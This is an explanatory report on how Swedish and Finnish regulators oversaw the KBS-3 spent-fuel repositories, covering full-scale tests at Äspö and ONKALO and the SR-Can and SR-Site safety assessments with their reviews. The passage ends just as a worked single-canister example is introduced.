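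When Posiva applied for the construction licence at the end of 2012, STUK inspected the company's safety culture, management, resources and competence as well as its documents, and extended the inspections to its suppliers. Posiva delivered the documents in batches and updated them during 2013 and 2014, partly because STUK had asked for clarification.

STUK's favourable opinion in 2015 came with further checks that let it intervene before the next licence application. Posiva could not excavate the tunnels for the canisters until STUK had reviewed tests of how to install the canisters, clay and backfill. Posiva also had to use the first of those tunnels to prove that its system for identifying suitable rock was reliable. Between the construction and operating licences, STUK was to follow Posiva's development work on the barriers, and it told the company which parts of the safety case to improve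 for the operating licence.

STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising the project and assessing its safety since 2000, according to STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026). That averages about ten people working full time for 26 years, a small group for the world's first repository of this kind but large enough for some people to know the project well.

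### Did the regulators get too close?

The nuclear companies in both countries pay for the regulators' work through compulsory fees. A company cannot choose its regulator or stop paying after a bad review, so the fees give it little direct influence over the result.

Long acquaintance with the developers is a more serious risk, because the regulators' way of working depended on it. SKI tried to influence SKB's investigations before SKB had applied, and STUK approved Posiva's work stage by stage. After many years of this, a regulator may find it hard to reject a project, since rejection would suggest that its own earlier advice was wrong.

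The regulators also kept using the same people. Neil Chapman advised SKI on SITE-94 and later chaired INSITE. Joel Geier helped write the SITE-94 report, joined INSITE, and then reviewed the groundwater part of SR-Site for SSM. Björn Dverstorp managed SITE-94 in its last years and worked on the review of SR-Site. Öivind Toverud belonged to the SITE-94 group, was later one of the project leaders for INSITE's final report, and, as a consultant, compared the two candidate sites in *Jämförande bedömning av platserna Forsmark och Laxemar som lämpliga för slutförvar* (Toverud 2010). For SR 97, SKI had also used consultants who had recently done research for it.

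People who learned the subject from the same exercises may overlook the same things. This continuity does not mean that anyone favoured SKB, and a newcomer would have struggled to follow the subject. Competitive tendering in 2011 and the NEA's reviews brought in some reviewers from outside this group.

Foreign experts have examined the relationship between the Swedish regulators and the industry at least once. SKI's *Annual Report 1995/96* (1997) records that SKI itself asked the government for an international commission to do this. The commission's members included a former official of the American nuclear regulator and specialists in offshore oil and aviation safety. In the Swedish Ministry of the Environment's *Swedish Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1996), the commission concluded that the work of SKI and SSI adequately served its purpose, and recommended changes mainly to procedures.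 This is only mild reassurance about the repository, because the commission also covered reactor safety and finished 15 years before SKB applied for a licence.

In January 2018, SSM recommended approving the Swedish repository, while the court wanted more evidence on the canister. SSM may have become too easily satisfied, or it may have understood the evidence better than the judges did. Outsiders can judge for themselves from the Technical Notes and SKB's answers, but they cannot see the red, yellow and green grades, which would show which doubts SSM's staff had taken most seriously.

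## Full-scale tests underground at Äspö and ONKALO

SSM's staff and outside experts could redo SKB's calculations, but the calculations depend on assumptions about how clay, copper and rock behave together. The most direct way to check those assumptions is to build part of a repository and monitor it. Swedish engineers began such tests in the 1970s in the Stripa mine, where they tested heated clay at half scale. The Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory, outside Oskarshamn, was ready for full-size experiments in 1995.

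Äspö will never hold waste, so SKB can flood its tunnels and dig up canisters without harming a repository. Posiva had less freedom in ONKALO, which it began digging in 2004, because it planned to make the facility part of the Finnish repository.

### The Prototype Repository

*Prototype Repository* (Svemar, Johannesson and colleagues, 2016) describes SKB's copy of a short stretch of a KBS-3 repository, 450 metres underground at Äspö. SKB drilled ten narrow pilot holes in the tunnel floor, chose six and widened them to full size. Each held a full-size copper canister surrounded by bentonite. Electric heaters, starting at 1,800 watts per canister, simulated the heat from spent fuel. More than 1,000 instruments in the buffer and backfill measured temperature, moisture, pressure and movement.

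The tunnel was only 5 metres in diameter and a canister is almost 5 metres long, so the delivery machine had to drive forward while raising and lowering its load. The machine put the canisters in place as planned, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

SKB started the inner section, with four canisters, in 2001 and the outer section, with two, in 2003. A concrete plug sealed each section. SKB planned to open the outer section after about five years, to support its licence application, and the inner section after about twenty years, to support the application to start operating.

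Digging in the outer section began in November 2010, four months before SKB applied for its licence. The NEA's reviewers visited Äspö on 14 December 2011 (SKB 2011), just as the fieldwork was finishing. Laboratory work continued until 2013, so most of the results came too late for SR-Site.

### A flood and failing heaters

On 1 November 2004 SKB closed the drains around the experiment, and the water pressure rose quickly. The instruments indicated that water had flooded the backfill and buffer in both sections. In early December the heaters in holes 2 and 6 began to fail. SKB switched off the heaters in all six canisters and reopened the drains. On 15 December it restored power to every hole except hole 2, which stayed unheated for the rest of the experiment.

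Hole 6 had more problems. Its heaters were off for two months in 2005, and from 2008 they ran at about 1,150 watts instead of the planned 1,680 or so. *Water content and density distribution in buffer and backfill* (Sandén and Dueck, 2025) reports that heating in the inner section stopped in hole 3 in 2015 and in hole 1 in 2019. Only hole 4 was still heated, at 570 watts, when SKB decided to dismantle the section.

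A real canister contains no heaters, and the heat from spent fuel cannot switch off, so these failures are weak evidence about the KBS-3 design. But they spoiled much of the twenty-year record, and nobody can tell how much of the wetting in hole 6 came from the sudden rise in pressure.

The records were poor too. When the team went to lift the outer canisters, it could not find out whether they contained nitrogen or air, so it had to add precautions against a hydrogen explosion. *Review of quality assurance in SKB's repository research experiments* (2007), published by the Swedish regulator, had already covered the Prototype Repository and other Äspö tests, including LOT, the long-term clay test whose copper samples later became part of the corrosion dispute. It found no detailed quality requirements for SKB's experiments on the engineered barriers. Such records matter more in a repository,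 where they are the only evidence of what went into canisters that nobody expects to reopen.

### What the engineers found

SKB and Posiva dug up the outer section together, and six waste organisations from other countries later joined them. They removed a 200-tonne plug, 900 tonnes of backfill, 50 tonnes of buffer and the two canisters. The laboratory measured density and water content in about 9,300 samples, each within 48 hours.

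SKB had written down its predictions beforehand, so Svemar and colleagues could compare them with the findings, and many were accurate. The buffer reached about 93 °C, close to the forecast, and the rock around the holes did not flake. The clay had become slightly more brittle, also as predicted, but could still swell and block water. The plug let through no measurable water in 22 hours at about 13 times atmospheric pressure. SKB had designed it for 45 times atmospheric pressure but could not raise the pressure that far.

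SKB overestimated the density of the backfill. It predicted a dry density (the weight of solid material in each cubic metre) of 1,750 kilograms and found about 1,600, with less than 1,000 in places near the roof. The prediction matched measurements from 2003, but the instruments used then could not reach the loosest material, close to the rock. That year the installers had also divided the weight of the material by the volume of the tunnel, which gave 1,630. This figure was much closer because it included the loose material that the instruments had missed.

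Swelling had pushed the buffer up into the backfill by 153 millimetres in hole 5 and 176 in hole 6, within the limit of 200. The designers had assumed that the three clay blocks above each canister would expand equally, but most of the expansion was in the top block, whose density fell below the requirement.

Some of the iron in the clay had been chemically reduced, which requires another substance to supply electrons. The team could not identify that substance, which remains unknown, but too little copper had corroded for copper to be the source.

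Retrieval of the inner section began on 2 January 2023, according to SKB. Sandén and Dueck took about 4,600 samples from the buffer in each of the four holes. The top blocks had again swollen too much. Their dry density was mostly between 1,300 and 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre, compared with a planned average of 1,570 for the whole buffer.

The inner section also gives some idea of how well measurements in an empty hole predict what will happen later. Before installing the clay, SKB used plastic bags to collect water from wet fractures and pressed nappies against the rock to absorb smaller seepage.

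| Hole | Inflow before installation (litres a minute) | End of heating | Lower part of the buffer at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2019 | Largely saturated |
| 2 | 0.002 | 2004 | Partly unsaturated |
| 3 | 0.003 | 2015 | Largely saturated |
| 4 | 0.0007 | When SKB decided to dismantle | Partly unsaturated |

The buffers in the two holes with the most inflow became saturated, while the other two were still taking up water after some 21 years, so the inflow measurements ranked the holes correctly. The evidence is thin, though, because inflow to holes 2 and 3 differed by only about a litre and a half a day, and hole 2 had been cold since 2004. Tests of the clay's strength, permeability and minerals are still to come.

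### Getting a canister back out

SKB ran the Canister Retrieval Test at Äspö to find out whether workers could free a canister from swollen clay. SKB heated a single full-size hole 420 metres underground from October 2000 to October 2005 (Kristensson and Börgesson, 2015, *Canister Retrieval Test*). The heaters reached 2,600 watts (Luo and Christiansson, 2011, *Application of Flac2D to the Temperature Calculation and Approximate Damage Analysis*).

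SKB fed groundwater through strips of porous plastic on the wall of the hole to wet the clay faster. Nine steel cables held down a lid and a concrete plug, which resisted the swelling clay in place of a backfilled tunnel above.

At installation, SKB expected the clay beside the canister to become saturated in two to three years, and the clay above and below it in five to ten. After five years only the clay above the canister was still unsaturated. That fits the forecast, but SKB had intended to demonstrate retrieval after full saturation and ended the test slightly before then.

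Workers dug out and sampled the clay down to the middle of the canister. Below that, they flushed the clay with a weak calcium chloride solution, which turned it into a slurry they could pump away. The machine that had delivered the canister then lifted it out without difficulty. SKB had planned to compare methods in two holes, but it used only one and tried flushing only around the lower half of the canister. The canister also gave off no radiation, so workers could stand much closer to it than to one containing real fuel.

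SKB's computer models reproduced the heat in the test well and the movement of water fairly well. The mechanical models, which calculate how the clay swells and presses on its surroundings, were the least certain and often needed new settings for each situation.

SKB used data from this test to fit its model of how the buffer wets. SSM's *SR-Site Independent Modelling of Engineered Barrier Evolution and Coupled THMC* (2012), a Technical Note from the SR-Site review, found that SKB's modelling mostly supported its conclusions about the barriers but left some questions without adequate answers. A model will naturally agree with the data used to fit it, and this hole was supplied with water evenly, unlike a naturally wetted one. In the best-fitting model of the Prototype Repository's outer section, water seeped in evenly through the rock around the holes, but the humidity sensor readings suggested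 otherwise.

### ONKALO and the choice of canister positions

Posiva could sample the rock at Olkiluoto only through boreholes when working from the surface. In ONKALO, its geologists could examine the rock directly and check their earlier understanding of it. Posiva then used the results in its application for the construction licence, as World Nuclear News' *Manufacture of Onkalo buffer installation system completed* reports.

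Comparing forecasts with the actual rock matters most when Posiva decides where to put the canisters. Posiva developed a rock suitability classification to decide which rock is good enough for tunnels and holes. A classification made before digging is a forecast, which Posiva can check only by digging. In 2010 it excavated a demonstration tunnel and experimental holes in ONKALO to show that it could meet its own requirements for them.

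STUK (2015) accepted such demonstrations as sufficient for a construction licence, but left Posiva to prove the classification in the first deposition tunnels. Posiva would lose some canister positions if it found an error there, but an error found after years of disposal could affect many canisters already in the ground.

### The full-scale system test

Posiva used a 50-metre stretch of the demonstration tunnel, 420 metres down, for its full-scale system test. *Posiva's Onkalo FST (Full-Scale In Situ System Test)* describes two canisters with heaters, clay buffer, clay backfill, a reinforced concrete plug and 500 sensors. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva plugs repository demonstration tunnel*, Posiva installed the canisters in summer 2018 and finished the backfill that December. It cast the plug the following May with 130 cubic metres of concrete.

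The test is more like the real repository than any test at Äspö, because it is in the same rock and at nearly the same depth. It also uses blocks and pellets of swelling clay as backfill, while the Prototype Repository used mostly crushed rock.

Measured results are harder to find. *Three-dimensional thermo-hydro-mechanical modelling of the full-scale in-situ system test (FISST)* (2026) simulates the experiment using models set up from laboratory tests of the same clays. It concludes that such modelling is feasible, a modest result eight years after the test began. Posiva does not appear to have dug up the two canisters, so probably nobody has yet compared predictions with an excavated test in the Finnish rock, as SKB and Posiva did together at Äspö.

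### What two decades of data can settle

These tests are good evidence that engineers can make the parts, put them in place in a wet tunnel and check the result. They also exposed weaknesses that SKB could fix. SKB replaced the mixture of clay and crushed rock with pressed clay blocks and pellets. It had decided on this change before opening the outer section, and the loose backfill then justified it. According to Regeringskansliet, SKB has since tested a robot at Äspö that fills tunnels with the blocks. SKB also added a layer of bentonite to the plug to make it more watertight. In 2020, after another full-scale test, it replaced the large discs and rings of buffer clay with layers of smaller blocks.

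Each design improvement makes the older results less relevant. The Prototype Repository's long record is for a backfill that neither SKB nor Posiva will now use around spent fuel. Handling tests are easier to update as the design changes, and Posiva rehearsed encapsulation with dummy fuel in its trial run of 2024 and 2025.

Even the longest of these tests lasted only about 20 years, a small fraction of 100,000 years. The tests are informative about heat, which peaks early, and about the first stage of wetting. But Äspö may not be a good guide to wetting at Forsmark, because fractures cross the Prototype Repository's tunnel every 3 to 10 metres, whereas SKB estimates that water-bearing fractures at Forsmark are more than 100 metres apart. Many holes at Forsmark could take far longer to become saturated than any test has lasted.

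A more basic difficulty is that slow changes are hard to detect in such short tests. If a reaction altered 0.1 per cent of the buffer's clay in seven years, laboratory analysis would probably not detect it, but at a constant rate the reaction would alter all the clay in 7,000 years. Finding no significant change after seven years therefore rules out only fast reactions. To exclude slower ones, SKB and Posiva need chemistry, models and comparisons with old natural clays. The tests also did not include an ice age, a large earthquake or real spent fuel.

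### Did ONKALO make refusal harder?

When Posiva applied for a construction licence at the end of 2012, it already had tunnels at repository depth on the site it wanted, but nothing comparable at the other three candidate sites. A refusal would have wasted years of work and sent Finland back to investigating sites from boreholes, which must have put some pressure on the government and on STUK to approve the application.

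STUK wrote in its 2015 statement that the decision in principle allowed Posiva to dig, and that it regulated the digging as it would work on a nuclear facility. The digging had also added considerably to knowledge of the site, and STUK reported that the studies had found nothing that would make Olkiluoto unfavourable for long-term safety.

That is a good answer to worries about the quality of the tunnels, but it is less convincing about the pressure to approve, because the studies never produced a bad or borderline result that would have tested STUK's willingness to refuse. However, much of the commitment came before the digging. By 2001 Eurajoki's council had approved the repository and parliament had ratified the government's decision in its favour.

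Because Sweden practised at Äspö, SKB had no repository tunnels at Forsmark to abandon when the government granted the licence in 2022, but it knew the rock at that depth only from boreholes. Digging at the site before licensing gives the authorities much better evidence, which is probably worth some loss of freedom to refuse a licence. The regulator would reduce that loss by publishing, before digging starts, a list of findings that would rule out the site.

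## SR-Can in 2006 and what its reviewers found

While the Prototype Repository was still running at Äspö, SKB made its first attempt to calculate long-term safety for sites where it might build a repository, Forsmark in Östhammar and Laxemar in Oskarshamn. It submitted this assessment, SR-Can, to the Swedish regulators on 1 November 2006.

### A rehearsal for the licence application

The "Can" in SR-Can stands for canister, because SKB had meant the report to support its application for the plant that will load the canisters. By the time SKB filed that application, also in November 2006, the application no longer required a report on long-term safety. SKB kept the name and used SR-Can as a trial run for SR-Site, the assessment that supported its later licence application.

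SKB's *Långsiktig säkerhet för slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle vid Forsmark och Laxemar* (2007), a simplified Swedish summary, explains that the company wanted SR-Can to provide a preliminary view of safety at the two sites and useful feedback for its engineers, drillers and researchers. SKB also wanted SKI and SSI to examine its method and its reading of their rules before anything depended on them.

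SKB had already published the method in a 2004 interim report. It used some Forsmark data there as examples, but considered them too sparse to judge the site. SKI, SSI and an international group of experts commented on the report, and SKB took their comments into account when it finished SR-Can. By 2006 SKB had results from the initial phase of drilling at both sites, but it left the final judgement of either site to SR-Site.

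### From a list of factors to a risk figure

SKB's *Long-term safety for KBS-3 repositories at Forsmark and Laxemar*, the main report, is 613 pages long. It follows a method of ten steps:

1. SKB lists the features, events and processes that could affect the repository, using earlier assessments and international databases. It removes those that are irrelevant to KBS-3.
2. It describes the starting point: the fuel, canisters and clay just after installation, and the rock as it was before digging.
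3. It describes outside influences, such as climate, large geological changes and future human actions.
4. It documents each known process inside the repository, including how well scientists understand it, when it matters and which other processes it affects. SKB neglects some processes and models many others.
5. It defines what each barrier must do, and how to tell whether the barrier is still doing it.
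6. It selects the input data by a fixed procedure and discusses their uncertainties in a standard format.
7. It works out one reasonable future for the repository, called the reference evolution.
8. It chooses further scenarios by asking how each barrier could stop doing its job.
9. It analyses those scenarios and estimates how much each adds to the risk.
10. It compares the result with the regulators' limits and passes the lessons on to the designers and researchers.

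For the reference evolution, SKB reconstructed the 120,000 years of the last ice age and assumed that they would repeat eight times in a million years. It chose the last ice age because geologists know it best and because it includes every type of climate the sites are likely to go through, but it did not offer the repetition as a forecast. The reconstructed ice reaches a maximum thickness of about 2,900 metres at Forsmark and 2,400 at Laxemar. Its weight raises the water pressure at repository depth by 26 and 22 megapascals respectively. (One megapascal is about ten times atmospheric pressure.) Ground cold enough to freeze the buffer reaches about 100 metres down at Forsmark and 60 at Laxemar, far above the canisters.

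SKB also calculated a greenhouse variant, in which the climate stays temperate for 50,000 years before the cold returns. This variant was better for the repository, because the worst strains occur during glaciation.

SKB based the further scenarios on three ways the buffer could be damaged (freezing, disappearing or changing chemically) and three ways the canister could break (corrosion, pressure or an earthquake). It tested each threat to the canister with an intact buffer and with each kind of damaged buffer.

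In the pressure scenario, for example, SKB took the reference evolution, which assumed well-made iron inserts, clay that swells as designed and ice as thick as in the last glaciation. It then considered manufacturing errors, clay that presses harder than planned and much thicker ice, and asked whether a canister could fail. If SKB found a reasonable possibility of failure in any scenario, it added the consequences to the total risk. Otherwise it left the scenario out of the total, but could still calculate the consequences to show how much depended on that barrier. It also left out people drilling into the repository, as SSI's rules required.

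The NEA's reviewers had complained that SR 97 gave no formal reason for its choice of scenarios. SR-Can improved on this by letting a reader take any barrier function and look for the scenario that covers it. SKB admitted that the choice always involves some judgement, and that nobody can prove with mathematical rigour that a set of scenarios is complete.

SKB also calculated hypothetical cases with the canisters, the clay or both missing. The Swedish government's advisers had been unable to tell from SR 97 how much the rock contributed, and these cases are a direct way to find out.

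### Safety functions and their indicators

A safety function is a job that a barrier must keep doing. Each one has an indicator that engineers can measure or calculate, such as the pressure that the swollen clay exerts, and SKB attached a threshold to the indicator where it could. SR-Can has fifteen safety functions: three for the canister, seven for the buffer, one for the backfill and four for the rock. The table lists some of them.

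| Safety function | Indicator | Threshold in SR-Can |
|---|---|---|
| The canister resists corrosion | Remaining copper thickness | Above zero |
| The canister withstands pressure | Strength of the canister | Greater than the combined pressure of water and clay |
| The buffer stops water flowing past the canister | Swelling pressure | Above 1 megapascal |
| The buffer suppresses microbes | Swelling pressure | Above 2 megapascals |
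| The buffer keeps the canister from sinking | Swelling pressure | Above 0.2 megapascal |
| The buffer filters out fine particles | Density | Above 1,650 kg per cubic metre |
| The buffer cushions the canister against rock movement | Density | Below 2,050 kg per cubic metre |
| The buffer resists chemical change | Temperature | Below 100 °C |
| The buffer does not freeze | Temperature | Above −5 °C |
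| The rock supplies water that keeps the clay together | Calcium and similar ions in the groundwater | Above 1 millimole per litre |
| The rock supplies water that does not let chloride attack the copper | Acidity and chloride | pH above 4, or chloride below 3 moles per litre |
| The rock stays mechanically stable | Shift along a crack through a canister hole | Below 10 centimetres |

The buffer's density has a lower and an upper limit because loose clay lets particles through, while very dense clay is stiff and passes the force of a rock movement on to the canister. Swelling pressure has three limits because a buffer that loses clay deteriorates in stages. Below 2 megapascals, microbes may become active and produce sulphide, which corrodes copper. Below 1 megapascal, water may begin to flow past the canister. The canister could sink through the clay only below 0.2 megapascals.

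SKB did not set numerical limits for every indicator. It wrote only that the groundwater's total salt content and sulphide should be "limited". The sulphide concentration the copper can withstand depends on how much water carries the sulphide to it and for how long, so no single concentration separates safe from unsafe.

### Why a missed threshold is not a failure

If every safety function holds, all the canisters stay sealed and nothing escapes. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the canisters do not necessarily leak, but SKB can no longer assume that the barrier is working and has to calculate what happens next.

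In SR-Site, SKB (2011) could not entirely exclude a layer of altered clay next to the canister, because scientists are not certain how high temperatures affect the buffer in the long term. That layer would lose its swelling pressure, and the unaltered clay around it would swell and compress it. SKB judged that the pressure would fall below 1 megapascal only if most of the buffer changed, which it thought very unlikely.

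SR-Can's thresholds refer to the density of water-saturated clay. For example, the top clay blocks in the inner section at Äspö swelled too much, and their saturated density would be roughly 1,830 to 1,900 kilograms per cubic metre. This missed the design value but stayed within SR-Can's range.

Copper thickness differs from the other indicators because once it reaches zero anywhere, the canister has a hole. Safety then depends on how well the iron, fuel, clay and rock slow the release, and the repository may still meet the risk limit.

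A weakness of this method is that SKB looks hardest where a threshold is missed, so it may overlook a problem if the threshold is too generous. For example, SR-Can allowed the rock to shift by up to 10 centimetres, but SKB later designed the canister to survive a shift of 5.

### How meltwater could lead to a corroded canister

SR-Can's most serious chain of events begins with meltwater at the bottom of an ice sheet, which the pressure above can drive deep into the rock. This water contains very few dissolved salts and may dilute or replace the salty groundwater around the canisters for long periods.

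Bentonite consists of tiny mineral sheets with negative charges on their surfaces. Calcium and similar ions help hold the sheets together. Where a crack crosses a canister hole, the clay swells a little way into the crack. If the water in the crack is too dilute, the outermost clay breaks up into fine particles, which the moving water carries away. More clay then swells into the gap, and the loss can continue for as long as dilute water keeps flowing.

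As the buffer loses mass, it becomes less dense and presses less hard on its surroundings. Once the pressure falls below 1 megapascal, SKB has to assume that groundwater can flow through the hole. Very little sulphide diffuses through an intact buffer, but flowing water supplies it steadily. Sulphide can turn copper into copper sulphide without oxygen.

Invented but plausible figures illustrate the timescale. Suppose that erosion has exposed 0.6 square metres of the canister, where the copper is 5 centimetres thick and weighs about 270 kilograms. One gram of sulphide can consume about four grams of copper, so roughly 67 kilograms would corrode through this copper. If one cubic metre of water carrying 0.3 grams of sulphide flows past each year, and all the sulphide reacts with the exposed patch, the copper lasts about 220,000 years. With ten times the flow, it lasts about 22,000 years.

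If the same sulphide attacked the whole surface of the canister evenly, the copper would last almost thirty times longer. The assessors therefore need to know how much water flows through the worst holes, how much sulphide it carries and how large an area it reaches. An average over the whole repository would hide these holes.

SKB added two complications that begin long before the ice arrives. While the repository is filling with water, the high pressure outside can force small channels through the fresh clay, and water flowing through them washes some of the clay out. SKB estimated the loss at no more than about 100 kilograms of the 20 tonnes in each hole. This loss is harmless by itself, but SKB had to add it to later losses. Heat from the fuel might also crack the rock closest to the hole, which would help sulphide reach the buffer. SKB could not rule this out, so it included the effect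 in its corrosion calculations.

### The calculated risks at Forsmark and Laxemar

In the reference evolution, erosion badly damages the buffer in at most a few holes during the first 120,000 years. Corrosion speeds up in those holes, sometimes greatly, but SKB expected no canister to fail in that period. Over a million years, it expected corrosion to penetrate at most a few of the more than 4,000 canisters.

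Earthquakes were the other credible cause of failure. SKB thought an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more near the repository was very unlikely but possible, and estimated that in the worst case it might break an isolated canister. The probability of at least one such earthquake increases with time.

| Cause of canister failure in the reference evolution | Failures SKB considered possible | Calculated risk, Forsmark and Laxemar |
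|---|---|---|
| Erosion of the buffer, then corrosion | None in the first 120,000 years, a handful in a million years | Below the limit throughout the million years |
| Large earthquake near the repository | An isolated canister in the worst case | Well below the limit throughout the million years |

SKB therefore expected no corrosion failures during the first 100,000 years or so, when the Swedish risk limit applies strictly. It concluded that a repository at either site would comply with the limit, but said it urgently needed more data from Laxemar.

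The reliability of this result depends mostly on the erosion calculation. Present-day groundwater flow and sulphide can be measured at depth, but nobody has observed an ice sheet washing clay out of a canister hole, and in 2006 the theory of how fast this would happen was immature. SKB itself named erosion as one of the main questions for further research, along with the cracking of rock by heat.

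### The regulators' review

SKI and SSI published their joint review in March 2008, and *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can* (Dverstorp and Strömberg, 2008) describes how they carried it out. SR-Can's main report and its nine principal supporting reports ran to almost 3,000 pages. Because SR-Can was preliminary and its data were limited, the authorities aimed lower than they would have for a licence application. They did not compare the two sites. They also used the review to try out the team of outside experts they would need to review the licence application.

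Three international panels worked in parallel, one on SKB's use of the site data, one on the engineered barriers and one on the assessment method. SKI (2008) published the work of the engineered barriers panel, and SSI's *International expert review of SR-Can* (2008) contains the findings of the assessment method panel. SKI's *Review of SKB's Safety Assessment SR-Can* (2008) collects reports by separate consultants on narrower questions, covering the copper shell, the chemical erosion of the buffer and SKB's data and computer codes. The authorities also invited comments from Östhammar, Oskarshamn and the environmental groups.

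The authorities repeated part of SKB's calculations with independent models. SSI had begun building its own models of how radioactive substances spread through a landscape in 2004, and SSI (2008) reports consequence calculations for SR-Can. SSI credited SKB with improving its methods.

The joint review found that SKB's method broadly followed the rules, though parts of it needed more work. The other findings were more critical.

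The authorities wanted SKB to know more about a few critical processes that could greatly change the calculated risk, such as buffer erosion. This was the most important scientific criticism, because any error in the erosion result carries over into the corrosion result. If erosion opened twice as many holes to flowing water, the copper would be at risk in about twice as many places. The review also has separate sections on local corrosion, early corrosion, corrosion over the ice ages and oxygen carried down by meltwater. The NEA's team had already raised the oxygen question in 2000.

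The authorities called SR-Can's quality assurance "not sufficient for a licence application". SKB had a plan for checking its data, models and expert judgements, but had applied only part of it. The consultants who reviewed it made spot checks because a full audit would have been disproportionate for a preparatory assessment. In the reports on individual processes, some descriptions were too short for a reader to judge whether SKB had treated the issue reasonably. Some important claims had neither an argument nor a reference, and SKB left several questions for later studies.

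**Manufacturing.** SKB's calculations assume that the canisters and clay initially meet their specifications, within stated tolerances. The authorities wanted a stronger link between those assumptions and the routines for making, testing and installing the parts. They thought SKB's quality routines were well advanced for the canister, but not for the buffer and backfill. Their view later gained some support when SKB excavated at Äspö and found the backfill looser than it had predicted.

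The authorities asked for a fuller account of possible releases soon after closure. SR-Can's expected scenario included no early releases, but SSI's rules required the most detailed analysis for the first thousand years.

The reviewers' criticisms did not stop SKB from doing anything, because SR-Can was not part of the licensing process. SKI and SSI could point out shortcomings, and SKB could accept them, without putting a licence application at risk. This is a strong argument for a trial assessment, although a trial is useful only if the company then changes the report.

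### What SKB changed

SKB's record of its answers, dated September 2011, is 189 pages long. It reprints the authorities' findings, in more than 190 numbered points, with SKB's answer after each. The answers are SKB's own account, but Bennet's 2012 review of SR-Site for SSM provides an outside check on some of them.

In 2008 the authorities asked SKB to make clear which of its many supporting documents formed part of the safety case. SKB answered that it had settled the structure of the application documents and told SSM about it. Yet Bennet made the same complaint a year later. For example, SR-Site's analysis of copper corrosion cited a 1986 paper on how dissolved substances move, even though SKB had a 2010 report that tested where the paper's approach was valid. Bennet could not tell whether the older analysis still counted as part of the safety case. SKB may have given SSM a list that Bennet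 had not seen, but readers of the main report had the same difficulty as in 2006.

SKB's answer on manufacturing was more substantial. In 2009 SKB used SR-Can and some later analyses to write design premises, the requirements each part of the repository must meet for long-term safety. Engineers then designed the barriers to those requirements, and SKB planned to revise them again after SR-Site. Bennet still had a reservation about the clay, because SKB's analyses used one average density for the buffer in each hole and so assumed that swelling would even out any local gaps or loose patches.

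| Criticism in 2008 | What SKB did for SR-Site | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of buffer erosion, and so of the corrosion that follows it, was too thin | Analysed copper corrosion in a separate report and treated erosion followed by corrosion as one of the two main routes to canister failure | Bennet could not trace the number of affected holes from the main report |
| Quality assurance was not good enough for a licence application | Presented a quality plan to SSM and carried out internal and external audits | |
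| SKB had not checked the quality of old data and references | Required authors to assess the quality of every data source and the adequacy of their references | Bennet found that the status of some older reports was still unclear |
| Readers could not tell which documents belonged to the safety case | Settled the structure of the application documents and informed SSM | Bennet still could not tell |
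| Descriptions of processes were uneven, and some claims lacked support | Gave authors written instructions and had experts review the use of international research | |
| Assumptions about the finished barriers had too weak a link to manufacturing and testing | Wrote design premises, and production reports for each barrier and for the tunnels and holes | Bennet questioned the use of an average clay density for each hole |
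| The explanation of the method was scattered over several chapters | Extended the chapter on method and rewrote the summary | SKB found some repetition hard to avoid |
| SKB had said too little about early releases | Calculated the consequences of small holes in the canisters | SKB left these cases out of its risk figure |

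## SR-Site in 2011 and the Nuclear Energy Agency's review

SKB submitted SR-Site on 16 March 2011 as part of its application to build a repository for 6,000 canisters at Forsmark. SKB's central calculation gave an average of 0.12 canisters corroding through in a million years, or roughly a one in nine chance that at least one would. Earthquakes would break another 0.078 on average. The Swedish government asked the NEA to arrange a review by foreign specialists of whether the argument behind such figures was credible.

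### How many canisters would fail

SKB ruled out canister failure from pressure. Thick ice, deep groundwater and unusually dense clay could together exert at most about 50 megapascals on a canister, and in tests real canisters collapsed only at about 100 megapascals or more.

Corrosion is very slow as long as the clay stays in place. In *Corrosion calculations report for the safety assessment SR-Site*, prepared for SKB, Lilja (2010) calculated that all the corrosion processes together would remove less than 5 millimetres of copper in a million years. The danger is a deposition hole where dilute meltwater has washed the clay away, so that groundwater brings sulphide straight to the copper.

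The number of such holes depends on the fractures in the rock. Nobody can map every fracture from boreholes, so SKB generated random networks with the same statistics as the rock at Forsmark. It also tried three assumptions about whether larger fractures carry more water.

| Link between a fracture's size and its water flow | Average failures by corrosion in a million years | The same, if every hole had no protection from its clay from the start |
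|---|---|---|
| Partial (SKB's central case) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Strict | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| None | 0.65 | 1.2 |

SKB chose the partial link as its central case because it agrees best with measurements at the site. That choice may well be right, but the other two cases give results about five times higher.

The last column addresses a criticism from 2008, when the regulators told SKB that it knew too little about buffer erosion. SKB still could not say exactly how fast the clay would erode, but it showed that the rate makes little difference. Even if every hole lost its clay on the first day, the number of failures would less than double, because most holes have so little flowing water that a canister would last a million years without clay.

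The sulphide data are a weaker point. SKB used 46 measurements from Forsmark. The highest, about 4 milligrams a litre, was ten times the next highest and accounts for about half the average of the whole set. The expected number of canister failures in the central case was 0.12. It fell to 0.06 when SKB deleted this sample, and rose to 0.21 when SKB instead added a hypothetical sample twice as high. More samples are needed because a single one can change the result this much. However, SKB assumed that each hole keeps the same sulphide concentration for a million years. If the concentration at each hole instead varied over time around the site average, no canister would fail under any of the three fracture models.

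SKB also re-examined whether glacial meltwater could carry oxygen down to the canisters, a question the NEA's reviewers had raised in 2000. It considered an ice sheet whose melting edge stops above the repository for 1,000 years, so that the fast flow of water near the edge lasts much longer than if the ice kept moving. From the pauses in the last ice sheet's retreat, SKB estimated the chance of this at about 1 per cent in a million years. It calculated that oxygen would then reach 31 of the 6,000 canister holes. Even in the worst of them, with the clay already gone, the oxygen would corrode at most 6 millimetres of copper.

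SKB deliberately overestimated how many canisters earthquakes would break. It used the highest estimate of how often large earthquakes occur and placed all of them on the zone of weak rock where they would damage the most canisters. It assumed that any shift of more than 5 centimetres breaks a canister, although its modelling suggests that many canisters would survive a shift of 10 centimetres. It calculated a chance of about 1 in 40,000 that an earthquake would break a canister in the first 1,000 years.

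The earthquake figure also depends on SKB's staff recognising large fractures underground and not putting canisters there. SKB reports that its rule for rejecting holes catches more than 97 per cent of the critical positions, but that figure comes from simulations with idealised flat fractures. SKB expects its geologists to do better than the simulations because real fractures leave other clues to their size, but nobody could test this at Forsmark before digging.

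### One canister, from groundwater to risk

The calculation is easier to follow for a single hole. The water flow and erosion date below are invented, and the other inputs come from SR-Site or from the basic chemistry of copper and sulphide.

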